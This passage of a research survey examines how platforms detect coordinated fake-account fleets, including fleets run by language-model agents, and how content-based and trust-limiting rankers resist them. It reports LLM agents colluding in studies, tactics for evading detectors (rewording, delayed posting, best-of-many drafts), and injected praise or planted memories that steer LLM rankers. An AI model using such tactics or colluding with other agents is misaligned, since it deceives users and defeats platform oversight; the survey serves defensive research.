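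Real links aren't equally popular, so researchers often shuffle the data to estimate how often accounts would coincide by chance. They randomly reassign the account names many times and count how often different accounts still coincide. This is easy to get wrong. In *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*, Murtuza (2026) tested whether AI agents coordinated their edits on a small wiki. The first test gave strong evidence of coordination (p = 0.0005), but Murtuza had kept only pairs of edits by different agents before shuffling. All 2,286,667 pairs therefore counted as coordination, and no shuffle could produce more. In the corrected test, edits close together in time tended to come from the same agent. The agents did cooperate, as 4,320 of the 13,692 edits analyzed contained messages between them, so a test based only on timing can also miss real coordination.

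Luceri and colleagues extracted the clusters by scoring each account by eigenvector centrality, which is high for accounts connected to other high-scoring accounts, and typically keeping the top 2 percent. This cutoff always keeps some accounts, even if none coordinated, so they also inspected the resulting clusters by hand.

### TikTok before the 2024 election

Luceri and colleagues applied the method to about 793,000 TikTok videos on the US election, posted by 238,000 accounts in August and September 2024. Two behaviours gave the clearest clusters.

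| Shared behaviour | Month | Accounts | What they posted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same hashtags in the same order | August | 68 | Videos for one presidential candidate |
| Same hashtags in the same order | September | 68 | Debate clips beside unrelated footage |
| Links to the same site | August | 16 | Promotion of a film linked to another candidate |
| Links to the same site | September | 33 | The same film |

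Other evidence supports central control. All the account names in the August hashtag cluster began with the candidate's name, the accounts posted within five minutes of one another, and every video had the same watermark. More than a third of the videos had AI-generated voices, of nine types. In September, 21 of the 68 accounts had names made of "user" and a long number.

A search for accounts that posted at the same times found more groups, including accounts selling both Republican and Democratic merchandise and accounts that copied a popular stock-market channel. In September it found accounts asking for donations to families in Gaza. The method detects coordination whatever its purpose, so someone still has to judge whether it is deceptive. Searching for any one behaviour also misses some of the accounts. The hashtag search had found only 38 percent of the accounts in one September cluster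 detected through timing.

Several other signals failed to identify coordinated accounts. Accounts that replied to the same people, or remixed the same videos with TikTok's Duet and Stitch tools, were ordinary partisans. Matching transcripts also failed, because thousands of people reuse the same clips of speeches. *Detecting Coordinated Behaviour on Video-First Platforms* (2025) also found that the larger networks came from similarities that TikTok encourages, and concluded that many of these matches were probably organic.

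Nobody has a full list of the fleets on TikTok, so the researchers can't tell what share of them they found or how many of the accounts they flagged were genuine. They used strict cutoffs to limit false alarms and regard their count as a minimum. TikTok had removed only a small fraction of the flagged accounts. It may have missed the rest, disagreed with the researchers' judgment, or reduced the accounts' reach in some way outsiders couldn't see.

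### When the operator uses a language model

To measure what a detector misses, researchers need to know which accounts belong to a campaign. Antonakaki and Ioannidis created their own campaigns and added them to recorded messages from up to 195 real Telegram channels, without posting anything on Telegram. Each campaign had 5 to 20 invented channels. For each channel, a language model wrote ten ordinary posts a day in the style of a real channel, plus one or four posts a day that pushed a fictional story.

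They scored five detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random campaign channel as more suspicious than a random real one. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

| What the detector looks for | Campaign it catches | AUC | Campaign that evades it better | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text within an hour | Copied posts | 1.00 | Reworded posts | 0.36–0.53 |
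| Same link within an hour | Posts with a shared link | 1.00 | Posts without links | About chance |
| Posts in the same two minutes | Posts within five minutes | 0.95–0.97 | Posts spread over six hours | 0.42–0.54 |
| Similar wording | Reworded posts naming the same invented group | 0.86–0.93 | Reworded posts making vague claims | 0.74–0.80 |
| Similar meaning | Four campaign posts a day | 1.00 | One vague post a day | 0.87–0.94 |

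The detector that compared meaning performed best, even when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English. But its scores for the quiet campaigns overstate how well it worked, since on average at most one of the ten channels it ranked most suspicious belonged to the campaign.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis say that rewording, delaying and dropping links cost the operator nothing. These changes take no money, and they probably don't reduce reach on Telegram, where channels send posts straight to their subscribers. But delay does reduce reach on platforms that rank by recent activity. In the earlier trending example, an operator who spread posts over an hour needed twelve times as many. An operator who cuts each channel from four campaign posts a day to one also needs four times as many channels for the same output.

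Shared targets are harder to hide, because fake accounts can only lift a post by reacting to it. Suppose an operator gives each of 100 posts 200 likes. If the same 200 accounts do it every time, each pair of accounts has 100 likes in common. If the operator picks 200 accounts at random from a fleet of 10,000 for each post, the average pair has only 0.04 likes in common, which looks like chance, but the operator has to maintain 50 times as many accounts. Operators face a similar tradeoff with follows, because fake accounts that follow one another form a dense cluster, but without those follows they have to attract real followers.

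Shared infrastructure, such as devices and internet connections, is visible mainly to the platform. The way an account uses its browser may also help identify coordinated accounts. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) reports classifiers that missed none of 2,299 sessions in which AI agents drove a browser, even when the agents replayed recorded human behaviour. The researchers repeated the test ten times on the same sessions, so the true miss rate could still be one or two in a thousand. It was also a laboratory test, and detecting an agent does not show that an account is part of a coordinated group, because the agent may be working openly for one genuine user.

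Regular gaps between an account's posts or comments can also suggest that a program is running it on a schedule. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026), a study of Moltbook, found this pattern in 30,076 of the 38,199 accounts that passed earlier filters, including a minimum of ten posts or comments. Operators can add random delays, but accounts that react later are less useful for creating an early burst of engagement.

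### Coordination without a script

People who run AI agents may not need to give them a detailed plan, so these campaigns may lack another trace, the fixed schedule of a scripted campaign. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) simulated a social network of 50 agents that all ran on the same language model. Ten were operators who had to promote a political candidate and a new hashtag. The other 40 played ordinary users, half of them sympathetic to the campaign.

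The researchers varied how much the operators knew. In one version, the operators knew only their goal, and in another they also had a list of their teammates. In the last, they met every five rounds to review results and propose tactics, which a separate agent turned into a shared strategy. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Measure | Goal only | Teammates known | Strategy meetings | Ordinary agents |
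|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operators' reposts that went to fellow operators | 82% | 96% | 94% | – |
| Overlap in what they reposted | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Similarity of their own posts | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | about 0.62 |
| Reposts per operator post from ordinary agents | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 | – |

The list of teammates alone raised mutual reposting from 82 to 96 percent, and adding the meetings raised it no further. The agents also cited their teammates when explaining their choices, for example by saying that a repost would support a teammate's message. The agents' reach among ordinary agents grew, but their posts still drew only about one comment for every three posts, and their audience became no more varied.

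"Emergent" slightly overstates the result. According to the main text, the agents received no coordination guidelines, but according to the appendix, the prompt listing their teammates also included explicit instructions to coordinate. The goal-only result is perhaps more striking, because only 9 of the 49 other accounts each operator could repost (18 percent) were operators, yet they received 82 percent of the reposts. The hashtag, which only operators knew at the start, probably helped them find one another.

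These operators would be fairly easy to find, because their reposts overlapped about three times as much as those of ordinary agents and their posts were much more alike. But they had no reason to hide, since the simulation didn't penalise them for being detected. It also had only ten operators, almost all of whom interacted, so a fleet of thousands might behave differently.

### Test scores and new accounts

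Researchers still build detectors for single accounts that use language models, and they report very high scores. *TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combines an account's profile and wording, the estimates of two AI-text detectors, and the order of the account's posts, reposts and replies. It measures how repetitive that sequence is by how much it shrinks under file compression. TRACE-Bot correctly classified 98.46 percent of accounts in a dataset built around the fox8 botnet and 97.50 percent in a simulated dataset.

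Both figures come from training and testing on the same dataset. Researchers found the fox8 accounts through the ChatGPT refusals they had posted, which a more careful operator would have removed. The genuine accounts came from older collections, several from 2017 to 2019, so a classifier could succeed partly by learning to tell 2023 data from earlier data.

Katyal (2026), in *Account-history features for social bot detection*, detects bots without using text. On 2,432 old Twitter accounts, a classifier using account age, follower counts and similar details reached an AUC of 0.977, compared with 0.830 for one that used text. Rewriting the bots' posts lowered the text classifier's score on a test set from 0.842 to 0.785 and left the other classifier's score essentially unchanged. But 46 percent of the genuine accounts had Twitter's verified badge, compared with about 1 percent of the bots.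 The badge then went mostly to well-known people, who are easier to tell from bots than ordinary users are. Operators can also buy aged accounts, as those behind the Turkish trends apparently did.

Researchers usually test detectors by splitting a dataset at random, so accounts from one campaign end up in both the training and the test data. The review *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) argues that this inflates scores, and recommends training on older data and testing on newer data or another platform. Mukherjee and colleagues make the same argument about unseen communities on Moltbook. In *Generalizable Social Bot Detection via Multi-Granularity Summarization and Domain-Invariant Learning* (2026), Qiao, Tang and colleagues note that detectors often do worse on datasets they weren't trained on. They try to fix this by training on 13 datasets, and test on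 two later ones.

Detectors of coordinated accounts could become less accurate when a new AI model runs the accounts. *Agent or Human?* (2026) found a drop of this kind in detectors of code written by AI agents. For the two largest agents, the AUC was only about 0.70 when the training data contained none of that agent's work. Nobody has shown that these figures carry over to social accounts.

Bots can also adapt to the detector. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which 80 bots mixed with 225 recruits on a test network for five days. The bots learned by trial and error and lost points whenever a detector suspended one of them. Combining the recruits' reports with AI predictions identified bots better than either did alone. The bots did not use language models, and only 86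 recruits took an active part.

### How many real people a detector flags

A detector with a low error rate can still flag more real accounts than fake ones, because there are so many more real accounts. Suppose 1 percent of a platform's 100 million accounts are fake, and its detector catches 95 percent of the fakes but wrongly flags 1 percent of real accounts. It would flag 950,000 fake accounts and 990,000 real ones.

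| Share of accounts that are fake | Fakes caught | Real people flagged | Share of flagged accounts that are fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95,000 | 999,000 | 9% |
| 1% | 950,000 | 990,000 | 49% |
| 10% | 9,500,000 | 900,000 | 91% |

When 1 percent of accounts are fake, a detector can wrongly flag only about 1 in 2,000 genuine accounts if 95 percent of the accounts it flags are to be fake. If TRACE-Bot's 1.54 percent error rate applied equally to fake and genuine accounts, it would wrongly flag about 1 in 65 genuine accounts, or about 1.5 million on this platform.

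Requiring two signals would greatly reduce the number of real people flagged if the signals' errors were independent. With two detectors as good as the one above, the platform would still catch 902,500 fakes but flag only 9,900 real people. This is a good reason to combine behaviours such as hashtags and timing, as Luceri and colleagues plan to do. In practice the errors are not independent, because people in the same movement tend to use the same hashtags at the same time.

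### Fans, protesters and volunteers

Real people can look like a network of fake accounts when fans agree to post a hashtag at eight o'clock, protesters share the same video, or volunteers spread one list of shelters within minutes of a flood. Di Marco and colleagues point out that people also converge on the same behaviour without planning to, as they do with memes. Luceri and colleagues warn that a detector could mark legitimate activists as fake, or help someone suppress dissent.

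Some groups of real channels are also wrongly flagged more often than others. To catch 80 percent of the channels in their quietest campaign, in which each channel restated the story in its own voice, Antonakaki and Ioannidis had to use a cutoff that also flagged 17 percent of the real channels. It flagged 30 percent of those devoted to alternative geopolitics, 2 percent of the Palestinian and Arab ones and none of the Israeli ones. But in the first weeks of the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran, the detector for similar wording flagged five of the eight Israeli channels. The groups are small, but channels that repeat the same sources seem most likely to be wrongly flagged, whatever their politics.

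Detectors flag more ordinary accounts when a campaign succeeds. Antonakaki and Ioannidis also ran campaigns inside a simulated Telegram whose channels were language-model agents. Some ordinary agents began to repeat the campaign's story, and the detector then flagged many of them. None of the detectors worked well there, because the ordinary agents' posts were already about 40 times more alike than those of real channels. Posts on real platforms may also become more alike if more people have language models write them.

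Instead of removing the accounts it flags, a platform can give their reactions less weight in the ranking, much as the synchrony penalty did in the CoSimRec simulation. Suppose the platform with 100 million accounts counts a flagged account's like as a tenth of a like, and all accounts like posts equally often. The fakes' total influence falls by about 85 percent, even with the 50,000 that the detector missed. Genuine users as a whole lose 0.9 percent of their influence.

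That average hides uneven errors. If a protest has 10,000 supporters and the detector flags them all, their likes count as 1,000, perhaps on the day when reach matters most. The platform can limit the damage by discounting only the reactions that a cluster makes together, so that a fan who joins a hashtag campaign keeps full influence everywhere else. It can also send doubtful cases to human reviewers, as *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* recommends, but a two-day review would come too late for volunteers responding to a flood.

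When a platform removes a fake account, the operator learns of it at once and can replace the account. Quietly discounting the account's activity gives the operator much less information, but genuine users whose activity is discounted by mistake may not know they have anything to appeal. Discounting also leaves the fake accounts' replies in place, so people who open a thread can still find many of them agreeing with one another.

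## Ranking by content instead of reactions

To discount fake reactions, a platform first has to find the accounts behind them. It can avoid that problem by using a model to rank posts by their content. If the ranking ignores likes altogether, fake likes can't raise a post's rank, however many there are.

A platform can add such a model's quality score to its ranking formula, or use its spam label to remove a post or lower the post's score. It can also use the model to match a post's topic with the topics a user follows or has liked, so the post can reach readers before anyone has reacted to it. Some newer recommenders let an LLM agent search for items, read about them and choose which to show.

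### How X judges posts

X's scoring formula still relies on predicted reactions, but Grox, the service that checks posts for spam and rule-breaking, also rates their content. Aras's *The Public Code Behind xAI's "For You" Feed* reports that in the May 2026 code, Grox gives each post a quality score, a "slop score" and a list of topics, and rates replies from 0 to 3. The code does not show how the feed uses these scores.

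The August code does show content-based ranking for replies. Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Demoted, but not labelled* (2026) reports that a Grok model rates replies when either the thread's author or the account being answered has more than 15,000 followers. A rating of 0 sets the reply's ranking score to zero and usually adds a label that limits its visibility.

X uses a separate check for coordinated replies. A language model reads the thread and lists the posts that look coordinated. Fixed rules then discard the list if it omits the newest reply, if it has only one post, or if the thread's author has already answered the newest reply's author. Otherwise, X sets the ranking score of every listed post to zero.

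This check could catch accounts that never post at the same moment and share no links, because it compares what they wrote. But it skips direct replies to a thread's first post, so it would miss a hundred fake accounts that each praised a product once, directly under the advertisement, though another spam check might still catch them. It also skips threads whose authors fall below its 1,000-follower threshold, where spam reaches few people. The rule about answers from the thread's author works only if that author is not one of the fake accounts.

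X withholds the model's instructions "to reduce gameability", according to a comment in the code. Operators can still post variations and see which get through. X has also begun showing some users a page listing the labels on their accounts and posts, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. The page helps honest users find out why their reach fell, but it would also show an operator which posts X had caught.

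### Rankers that prefer machine-written text

A model that ranks posts by their content may favour the kind of text that fleets produce. The early evidence came from search systems that turn queries and passages into vectors, much as X's retrieval step does with users and posts. In 2024 Dai and colleagues found that such systems tended to rank AI-written passages above human ones with the same meaning, and called this *source bias*.

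Xion and Nejdl (2026) reproduced the result in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*. They searched two collections that contained every original passage and a rewrite of it by the language model Llama 2. For 300 scientific claims, the retrieval system Contriever ranked the right human passage first 24 percent of the time and its AI rewrite first 31 percent of the time.

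They then tested systems before and after training on MS MARCO, a large set of search questions paired with relevant passages. The table gives the human score minus the AI score, as a percentage of the average of the two, so a negative number means the system favoured AI text.

| System | Training on MS MARCO | Scientific claims | Search questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | Before | +19.9 | +17.7 |
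| Contriever | After | −25.5 | −22.6 |
| E5 | Before | −117.2 | +51.0 |
| E5 | After | −37.7 | −17.2 |

The untrained systems had no consistent preference between human and AI text, but both favoured AI text after training. The bias therefore seems to come from the training data, which a platform can change. However, training on AI-written passages also produced a strong preference for AI text, so the bias could grow as more of a platform's posts come from language models.

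Researchers disagree about why retrieval systems favor AI-generated text. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) attributes the bias to a preference for predictable wording, which language models tend to produce. Xion and Nejdl tested this and found that predictability matched relevance only about as often as chance. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) proposes instead that passages marked as relevant in the training data share surface features with AI text, and that the systems learn those features as a shortcut.

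Language models that choose between items show a similar preference. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) tested this in *AI-AI Bias* by showing a model two descriptions of the same thing, one by a person and one by a model, and asking, for example, which product a client should buy. The final version, published in *PNAS* in 2025, used 109 products, 100 paper abstracts and 250 film summaries. The same five models wrote the AI descriptions and made the choices, and saw each pair in both orders.

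Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, rebuilt the results from the published data. The five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77 to 95 percent of the time, while human judges chose them 36 percent of the time. Many choices depended on the order of the two texts, which pulled the results toward 50 percent, so the underlying preference may be stronger.

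The difference was smaller for abstracts. In the 2024 version, human judges chose GPT-4's abstracts 60 percent of the time, while most of the models chose them 70 to 82 percent of the time. GPT-4 may simply have written better abstracts. The human judges were research assistants, and Laurito and colleagues called that part of the study preliminary.

Żatuchin found little sign that models favoured their own writing over that of other models. The estimated advantage was 1.9 percentage points (95 percent interval −0.8 to 4.6). If that holds for newer models, an operator does not need to know which model a platform uses, because different models will probably favour the same text. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and so has a business interest in the question, but anyone can check the figures against the public data.

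Żatuchin reanalysed the old choices instead of running the experiment again, and all five models date from 2024 or earlier. Other studies give mixed results:

- *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) found that models preferred machine-written summaries to human ones, even when smaller models had written them.
- *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) found that models preferred résumés they had written themselves to equivalent human ones.
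- *The human-authorship halo* (2025) found no preference in literary writing. Models chose the AI text about half the time when they saw no label, about 40 percent of the time when a label correctly said AI had written it, and just over 60 percent when a label wrongly credited a person.

The last result matters for fleets because an AI persona is in effect a false label. If a platform's model uses the author's profile as input, a convincing human biography might raise the score of the same text.

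### When an agent picks the items

An agent that chooses products or posts usually reads what other users wrote about them, so fake reviews can influence it directly. Hou, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *ANTIDOTE*, collected 2,085 products and 131,459 reviews from the Chinese shopping sites JD and Taobao. They had the language models GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5 rank lists of about 50 products.

They then took the product that a model had ranked last and added a sentence of praise with no new facts, such as "This is the best purchase I have ever made", to some of its reviews. The product climbed further as they added praise to more reviews. Such praise is hard to single out as suspicious, since only about 20 percent of ordinary review text described anything specific.

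The Sieve defence changes the ranking model's input. A language model extracts specific claims from the reviews, such as "the battery lasts two days", and discards general praise. It then merges claims that mean the same thing and records only whether a claim appears, not how often. When every review contained empty praise, the last-ranked product rose only 2 places on Taobao. Without the merging step, it rose 13 places with GPT-5.5 and 17 with Qwen3.5.

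Hou and colleagues also added invented facts. The table shows how many places the last-ranked product gained when they altered 20 percent or all of its reviews.

| Defence | GPT-5.5, 20% | GPT-5.5, all | Qwen3.5, 20% | Qwen3.5, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 40 | 18 | 44 |
| Guarded prompt | 12 | 37 | 16 | 39 |
| SafeGEO, a defence designed for AI search | 10 | 30 | 13 | 30 |
| Sieve | 10 | 14 | 12 | 16 |

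Sieve removes most of the benefit of repetition, but a modest number of false claims still works nearly as well as it does with no defence. Sieve does not check whether claims are true. It also discards useful evidence by ignoring how many people make the same claim, so a hundred buyers who report that a kettle leaks count the same as one. An operator could exploit this by planting a single false complaint about a rival, though Hou and colleagues did not test that.

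The percentages don't show how many accounts an operator would need, because the researchers added sentences to existing reviews. An outside operator can't do that and would have to write new ones. Sieve raised the amount of text the models processed for each request from about 87,000 to 150,000 tokens, or word fragments. That may be acceptable for buying a laptop, but a feed selects from thousands of posts each time someone opens it. A platform could prepare the lists of claims in advance, but it would still need to process new posts quickly.

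Some experimental recommenders also keep a written memory for each user and each item, which a language model rewrites after every interaction. *Virus Cascade* (Hao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when someone plants a claim in such a system. The researchers simulated 100 users of a music shop and added one more whose memory contained four rare phrases. The added user took part only in the first of five rounds.

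By the end, 38 percent of the other users' memories contained at least one of the phrases, compared with 2 percent in runs without the extra user. Once a phrase had entered a memory, it was still there about 80 percent of the time in each later round. The claim itself spread less widely, reaching about 15 percent of all users. About 34 percent of users who shared an item with the extra user adopted the claim, compared with 26 percent of those one step further away and 7 percent of the rest. Nobody adopted it in control runs where the extra user chose the same items without the claim.

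Fake likes in an ordinary feed lose influence as real people see the post and ignore it. A written memory has no count of these reactions, so a claim can remain there until the model happens to drop it when rewriting the memory.

Hao and colleagues then ran a full attack using a reworded product description and fake users equal to 5 percent of the real ones. On average, the product reached the top 20 of 100 candidates for 38 percent of users, compared with 20 percent for the best older attack in each setting. Random ordering would also reach 20 percent, so the attack did about twice as well as chance. The test also assumed the product was already among the 100 candidates. The effect shrank when the researchers increased the population to 500 without adding fake users, and it faded over 20 rounds.

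Matching posts by topic can bring reactions back into the ranking. Xing, He and Li (2026), in *The Like Trap*, studied a simulated feed with this formula:

score = similarity to the user's profile × (1 + average similarity to the user's last five likes)

A post with a similarity of 0.8 to the profile and 0.5 to recent likes scores 1.20. A post with similarities of 0.7 and 0.9 scores 1.33, despite fitting the profile less well. In the simulation, LLM agents liked posts on the users' behalf. Once an agent had liked some planted posts, similar ones came to dominate its feed, including posts too far from its profile to qualify otherwise. The test favoured the attacker because it included 200 planted posts among about 2,000 ordinary ones and ignored popularity and age. Still, it shows that a feed that matches posts by content can be manipulated through the user's own likes.

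### One judge instead of a crowd

The main argument for ranking by content is that an operator gains nothing by adding accounts that only like posts. Sieve shows that a similar approach can work for text, since repeating a claim a hundred times adds little. A content ranking could also help newcomers, who have earned few reactions and little trust.

But instead of faking likes, an operator can generate more drafts. Suppose the quality scores of equally good posts vary with their wording and follow a bell curve. The best of 10 drafts will score about 1.5 standard deviations above average, and the best of 100 about 2.5, higher than 99 percent of ordinary posts. If different models score posts similarly, as Żatuchin's results suggest, the operator can score the drafts privately with any good model and post only the best one. This costs far less than running a hundred accounts.

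A high-quality post can also be fake. An invented eyewitness account of a flood may be clearer, more detailed and more moving than a real one, and a model that reads only the post can't determine whether its author was there. Google avoids part of this problem in its policies on mass-produced pages by judging why someone made the pages instead of whether AI wrote them, but a single post rarely reveals why someone wrote it.

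Relying on one model also removes the protection of many separate opinions. If 500 people judge a post independently, each with a 60 percent chance of being right, the majority is almost always right. A model that is right 90 percent of the time misjudges one post in ten, and it will mostly repeat the same mistakes if asked again. Using five different models helps less than it seems, because models can share a bias. All five models in Laurito and colleagues' study preferred GPT-4's product descriptions.

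The mistakes can be hard to see from outside. In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), computer scientist John Thickstun argues that decisions are moving into neural networks that even X's engineers can't fully understand. X's label page is also incomplete. Onyx Digital Intelligence found that X can set a reply's score to zero without adding a label if the author has a high reputation score or a government badge, so the page might show that author nothing.

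A platform can reduce the reward for polishing posts by using the model's score only as a pass mark. A post that clearly fails would lose its reach, but scoring far above the mark would bring no extra reach, so the best of 100 drafts would do no better than any other draft that passed. The platform would still need another way to order the posts that pass, and if it uses reactions, the fleet's likes count again.

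## Limiting the influence of unknown accounts

A platform that uses reactions can give likes from an unknown account very little weight, then increase the weight as evidence about the account builds up. If such a rule works, a fleet of 10,000 accounts has little more influence than one account, even if nobody has identified the fleet.

Researchers first studied this problem in peer-to-peer networks, where computers cooperate without a central server. These networks rely on redundancy, for example by storing a file on several machines, which doesn't help if one person owns all of them. Douceur showed in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that one participant can always pose as many without a central authority to vouch for identities, except under unrealistic assumptions. A network could make each newcomer solve a computing puzzle, but someone with a hundred times the usual computing power could pose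 as a hundred newcomers. If the network tested newcomers at different times, one person could use the same computer to solve the puzzle for each identity.

Social media companies are central authorities and could demand proof of personhood, but most know little about a new account beyond an email address or phone number. This section covers how much a ranking formula can limit the influence of such accounts without better information.

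### Copying the network

Cheng and Friedman proved in 2005 that no reputation formula can resist fake identities if it treats all accounts alike. Traupman, who builds on their result, defines a formula that treats accounts alike as one whose scores stay the same when the accounts swap names. The formula can use records of who linked to whom or who liked what, but it starts with no information about which accounts are trustworthy.

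The proof copies the whole network. In the earlier PageRank example, A links to B and C, B links to C, and C links to A. With the usual damping factor, A has a rank of 0.39, B has 0.21 and C has 0.40. Suppose B's owner creates three new pages and links them in the same pattern. The formula treats originals and copies the same, so each copy has the same rank as its original, and each original's rank halves because the total must still be 1. B had the lowest rank, but its owner now has a page tied with C for first place and holds 61 percent of the total rank.

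The same attack works against any formula of this kind, because an operator can build a fake network in which a fake account does whatever the most respected account did to earn its score.

The proof doesn't apply to a formula that starts from accounts the platform already trusts, because a copied network has no links from them. According to *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021), Cheng and Friedman also showed that some formulas of this type are Sybil-proof. One approach gives each link a limited capacity and scores an account by how much could flow to it from a trusted account. Fake accounts that depend on the operator's main account can't score higher than it does, because everything they receive has to pass through the links into that account.

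This guarantee is too weak for a feed because it only limits the score of each fake. A hundred fakes might all have the same score as the main account, and a feed adds up their likes. Starting from trusted accounts is not enough either. TrustRank does so, and a farm of one page could still multiply the value of an outside link by 3.6. To limit the total influence of a fleet of fakes, the formula has to divide a fixed amount of trust among the accounts.

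### Trust that spreads through friendships

Two well-known methods limit the influence of unknown accounts by assuming that fake accounts find it hard to befriend real people. Accounts in a fleet can form any number of friendships with each other, but each link from a genuine account to a fake one, called an attack edge, requires a real person's consent.

*SybilLimit* (Yu, Gibbons and colleagues, 2008) uses this limit. Every account takes many short random walks along friendships, each about as long as the logarithm of the number of accounts, and records the last friendship crossed in each walk. One account accepts another if their lists share an entry. In a network with 10 million friendships, two genuine accounts that each take 10,000 walks will share about ten entries (10,000² ÷ 10 million), so they will almost always accept each other. Walks that start in a fleet mostly stay there, because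 few friendships lead out. SybilLimit also restricts how many accounts each entry can admit, so a single match can't admit a whole fleet.

SybilRank, which Cao and colleagues published in 2012, is easier for a platform to run. As in TrustRank, trust starts at members the platform has checked and is split equally among each member's links. In SybilRank, the links are friendships and the process stops after about log n steps, where n is the number of accounts. The platform then divides each account's trust by its number of friends and examines the accounts with the lowest scores.

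The process must stop early, or trust will spread evenly over the fleet too. Suppose trust has already spread evenly among a million genuine accounts, so that each friendship carries the same small amount at every step. Over 20 steps, one attack edge carries 20 times that amount into the fleet, enough to give normal scores to 20 fakes with one friendship each. The fleet can divide this trust among its members but can't increase the total.

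In both methods, the number of fakes accepted is therefore roughly the number of attack edges times log n, which is about 20 in base 2 for a million accounts. The exact bound also includes a constant, which the table leaves out. In Yu and colleagues' experiments with a million honest accounts, SybilLimit accepted about 10 fakes per attack edge, compared with about 2,000 for an earlier method, SybilGuard.

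| Attack edges | Fakes accepted at 20 per edge | At the measured 10 per edge |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 500 |
| 500 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 50,000 |

If a fleet of 10,000 fake accounts has 50 attack edges (friendships with genuine accounts), the limit lets through at most about a tenth of the fleet. With 5,000 attack edges, the limit is far larger than the fleet, so it has no effect. Reaching 5,000 takes an average of only one genuine friend for every two fake accounts.

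When Cao and colleagues ran SybilRank on Tuenti, a Spanish social network, about 90 percent of the 200,000 accounts it ranked as most likely fake deserved suspension. Only about 5 percent of the accounts that Tuenti's staff inspected because of user reports were fake.

### How easily fakes make friends

Tuenti's fake accounts evidently had few genuine friends, but conversational agents are good at making friends. Even simple programs could do this in 2011. For *The Socialbot Network*, Boshmaf and colleagues ran 102 automated accounts on Facebook for eight weeks, and people accepted 3,055 of their 8,570 friend requests. The acceptance rate reached about 80 percent when the person and the bot already had many friends in common, so each new friendship made the next one easier.

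These bots averaged 30 friends each, about 60 times as many as each account in the fleet with 5,000 attack edges would need. In the million-account example, their 3,055 friendships would let in about 30,000 fake accounts at the measured rate.

Following someone on X is an even smaller commitment than accepting a friend request. The Iranian accounts described earlier gained nearly 80,000 followers, though some of those may also have been fake. But the reply network that Clemson researchers studied attracted almost no real followers. Trust that spreads through friendships would still stop a network like that, but an operator with the resources to run patient, likeable personas would get past it.

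A platform can count only links that are hard to get, such as mutual follows between people who have exchanged messages for months. But agents can also keep up conversations for months, and this stricter rule would cut off many genuine users who have few such links.

Even the looser rules disadvantage genuine users. New users have no friends who could pass trust to them. Both methods in effect find the tightly connected group around the trusted accounts, so a genuine community with few outside friendships, such as speakers of a minority language, can look like a fleet of fake accounts. The platform can choose trusted accounts in many communities, as Wu and colleagues did with subjects on the web, but only if it knows those communities exist.

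### Earning influence through good predictions

A platform can ignore friendships and judge accounts by their reactions. An account deserves influence if it likes things that other people later value. Resnick and Sami made this idea precise in *The Influence Limiter* (2007).

Suppose a platform estimates a 50 percent chance that Alice will like a post. An account with a weight of 0.01 has rated it highly, which on its own would suggest 90 percent. The platform moves its estimate only 1 percent of the way, to 50.4 percent. After Alice reacts, it updates the account's weight. In simplified form:

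new weight = old weight × (1 + error without the account − error of the account's suggestion)

Each error is the square of the difference between a prediction and the outcome, which is 1 if Alice likes the post and 0 if she doesn't. If she likes it, the errors are 0.25 and 0.01, and the weight rises to 0.0124. If she doesn't, they are 0.25 and 0.81, and the weight falls to 0.0044.

In the second case the account lost 0.0056 of its weight, while the error of the platform's actual prediction grew by only 0.004. The weight an account loses is at least as large as the harm it does, and its weight can't fall below zero. Therefore, an account's total harm, minus any help it gave, can't exceed its starting weight, and a fleet's total can't exceed the combined starting weight of its accounts.

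The platform chooses the starting weight. A lower weight restricts fleets of fake accounts more but makes newcomers wait longer to gain influence. In the table, 1 unit of harm equals turning a perfect prediction into a completely wrong one. The last column assumes that every rating is as informative as the successful rating above.

| Starting weight | Most net harm from 10,000 accounts | Successful ratings needed for full weight |
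|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 22 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 43 |
| 0.000001 | 0.01 | 65 |

Making the fleet 100 times less harmful requires only about 21 more ratings from a newcomer. That looks like a very good tradeoff, but the ratings have to be informative. If a hundred people have already liked a post and the estimate is 90 percent, a newcomer who agrees with them gains no weight. Users build up weight only by finding good posts before the crowd does, and many genuine users never do. If the platform kept a separate weight for every reader, a newcomer who had earned Alice's trust would still have none with Bob.

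The guarantee also lets an operator build up weight with a fleet of agents that predicts Alice's taste well, then use that weight to mislead the platform. Under the formula, the earlier help offsets the later harm. But the formula treats all predictions as equally important, so months of accurate likes on cat videos could offset several false posts in the week of an election. The guarantee also depends on Alice being real. If the later reactions come from other fake accounts, the fleet can increase its own weight.

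### Approval from people who usually disagree

*Bridging-based ranking* promotes content that people who usually disagree both approve of. The largest working example is Community Notes, which lets volunteers on X attach short corrections to posts. Other volunteers rate a proposed note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0), and X shows the note to everyone only if its score is high enough. X publishes the code and the ratings, so researchers can study Community Notes far more closely than they can study a feed.

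The core of the system is a formula adapted from collaborative filtering:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater term + note term + (rater viewpoint × note viewpoint)

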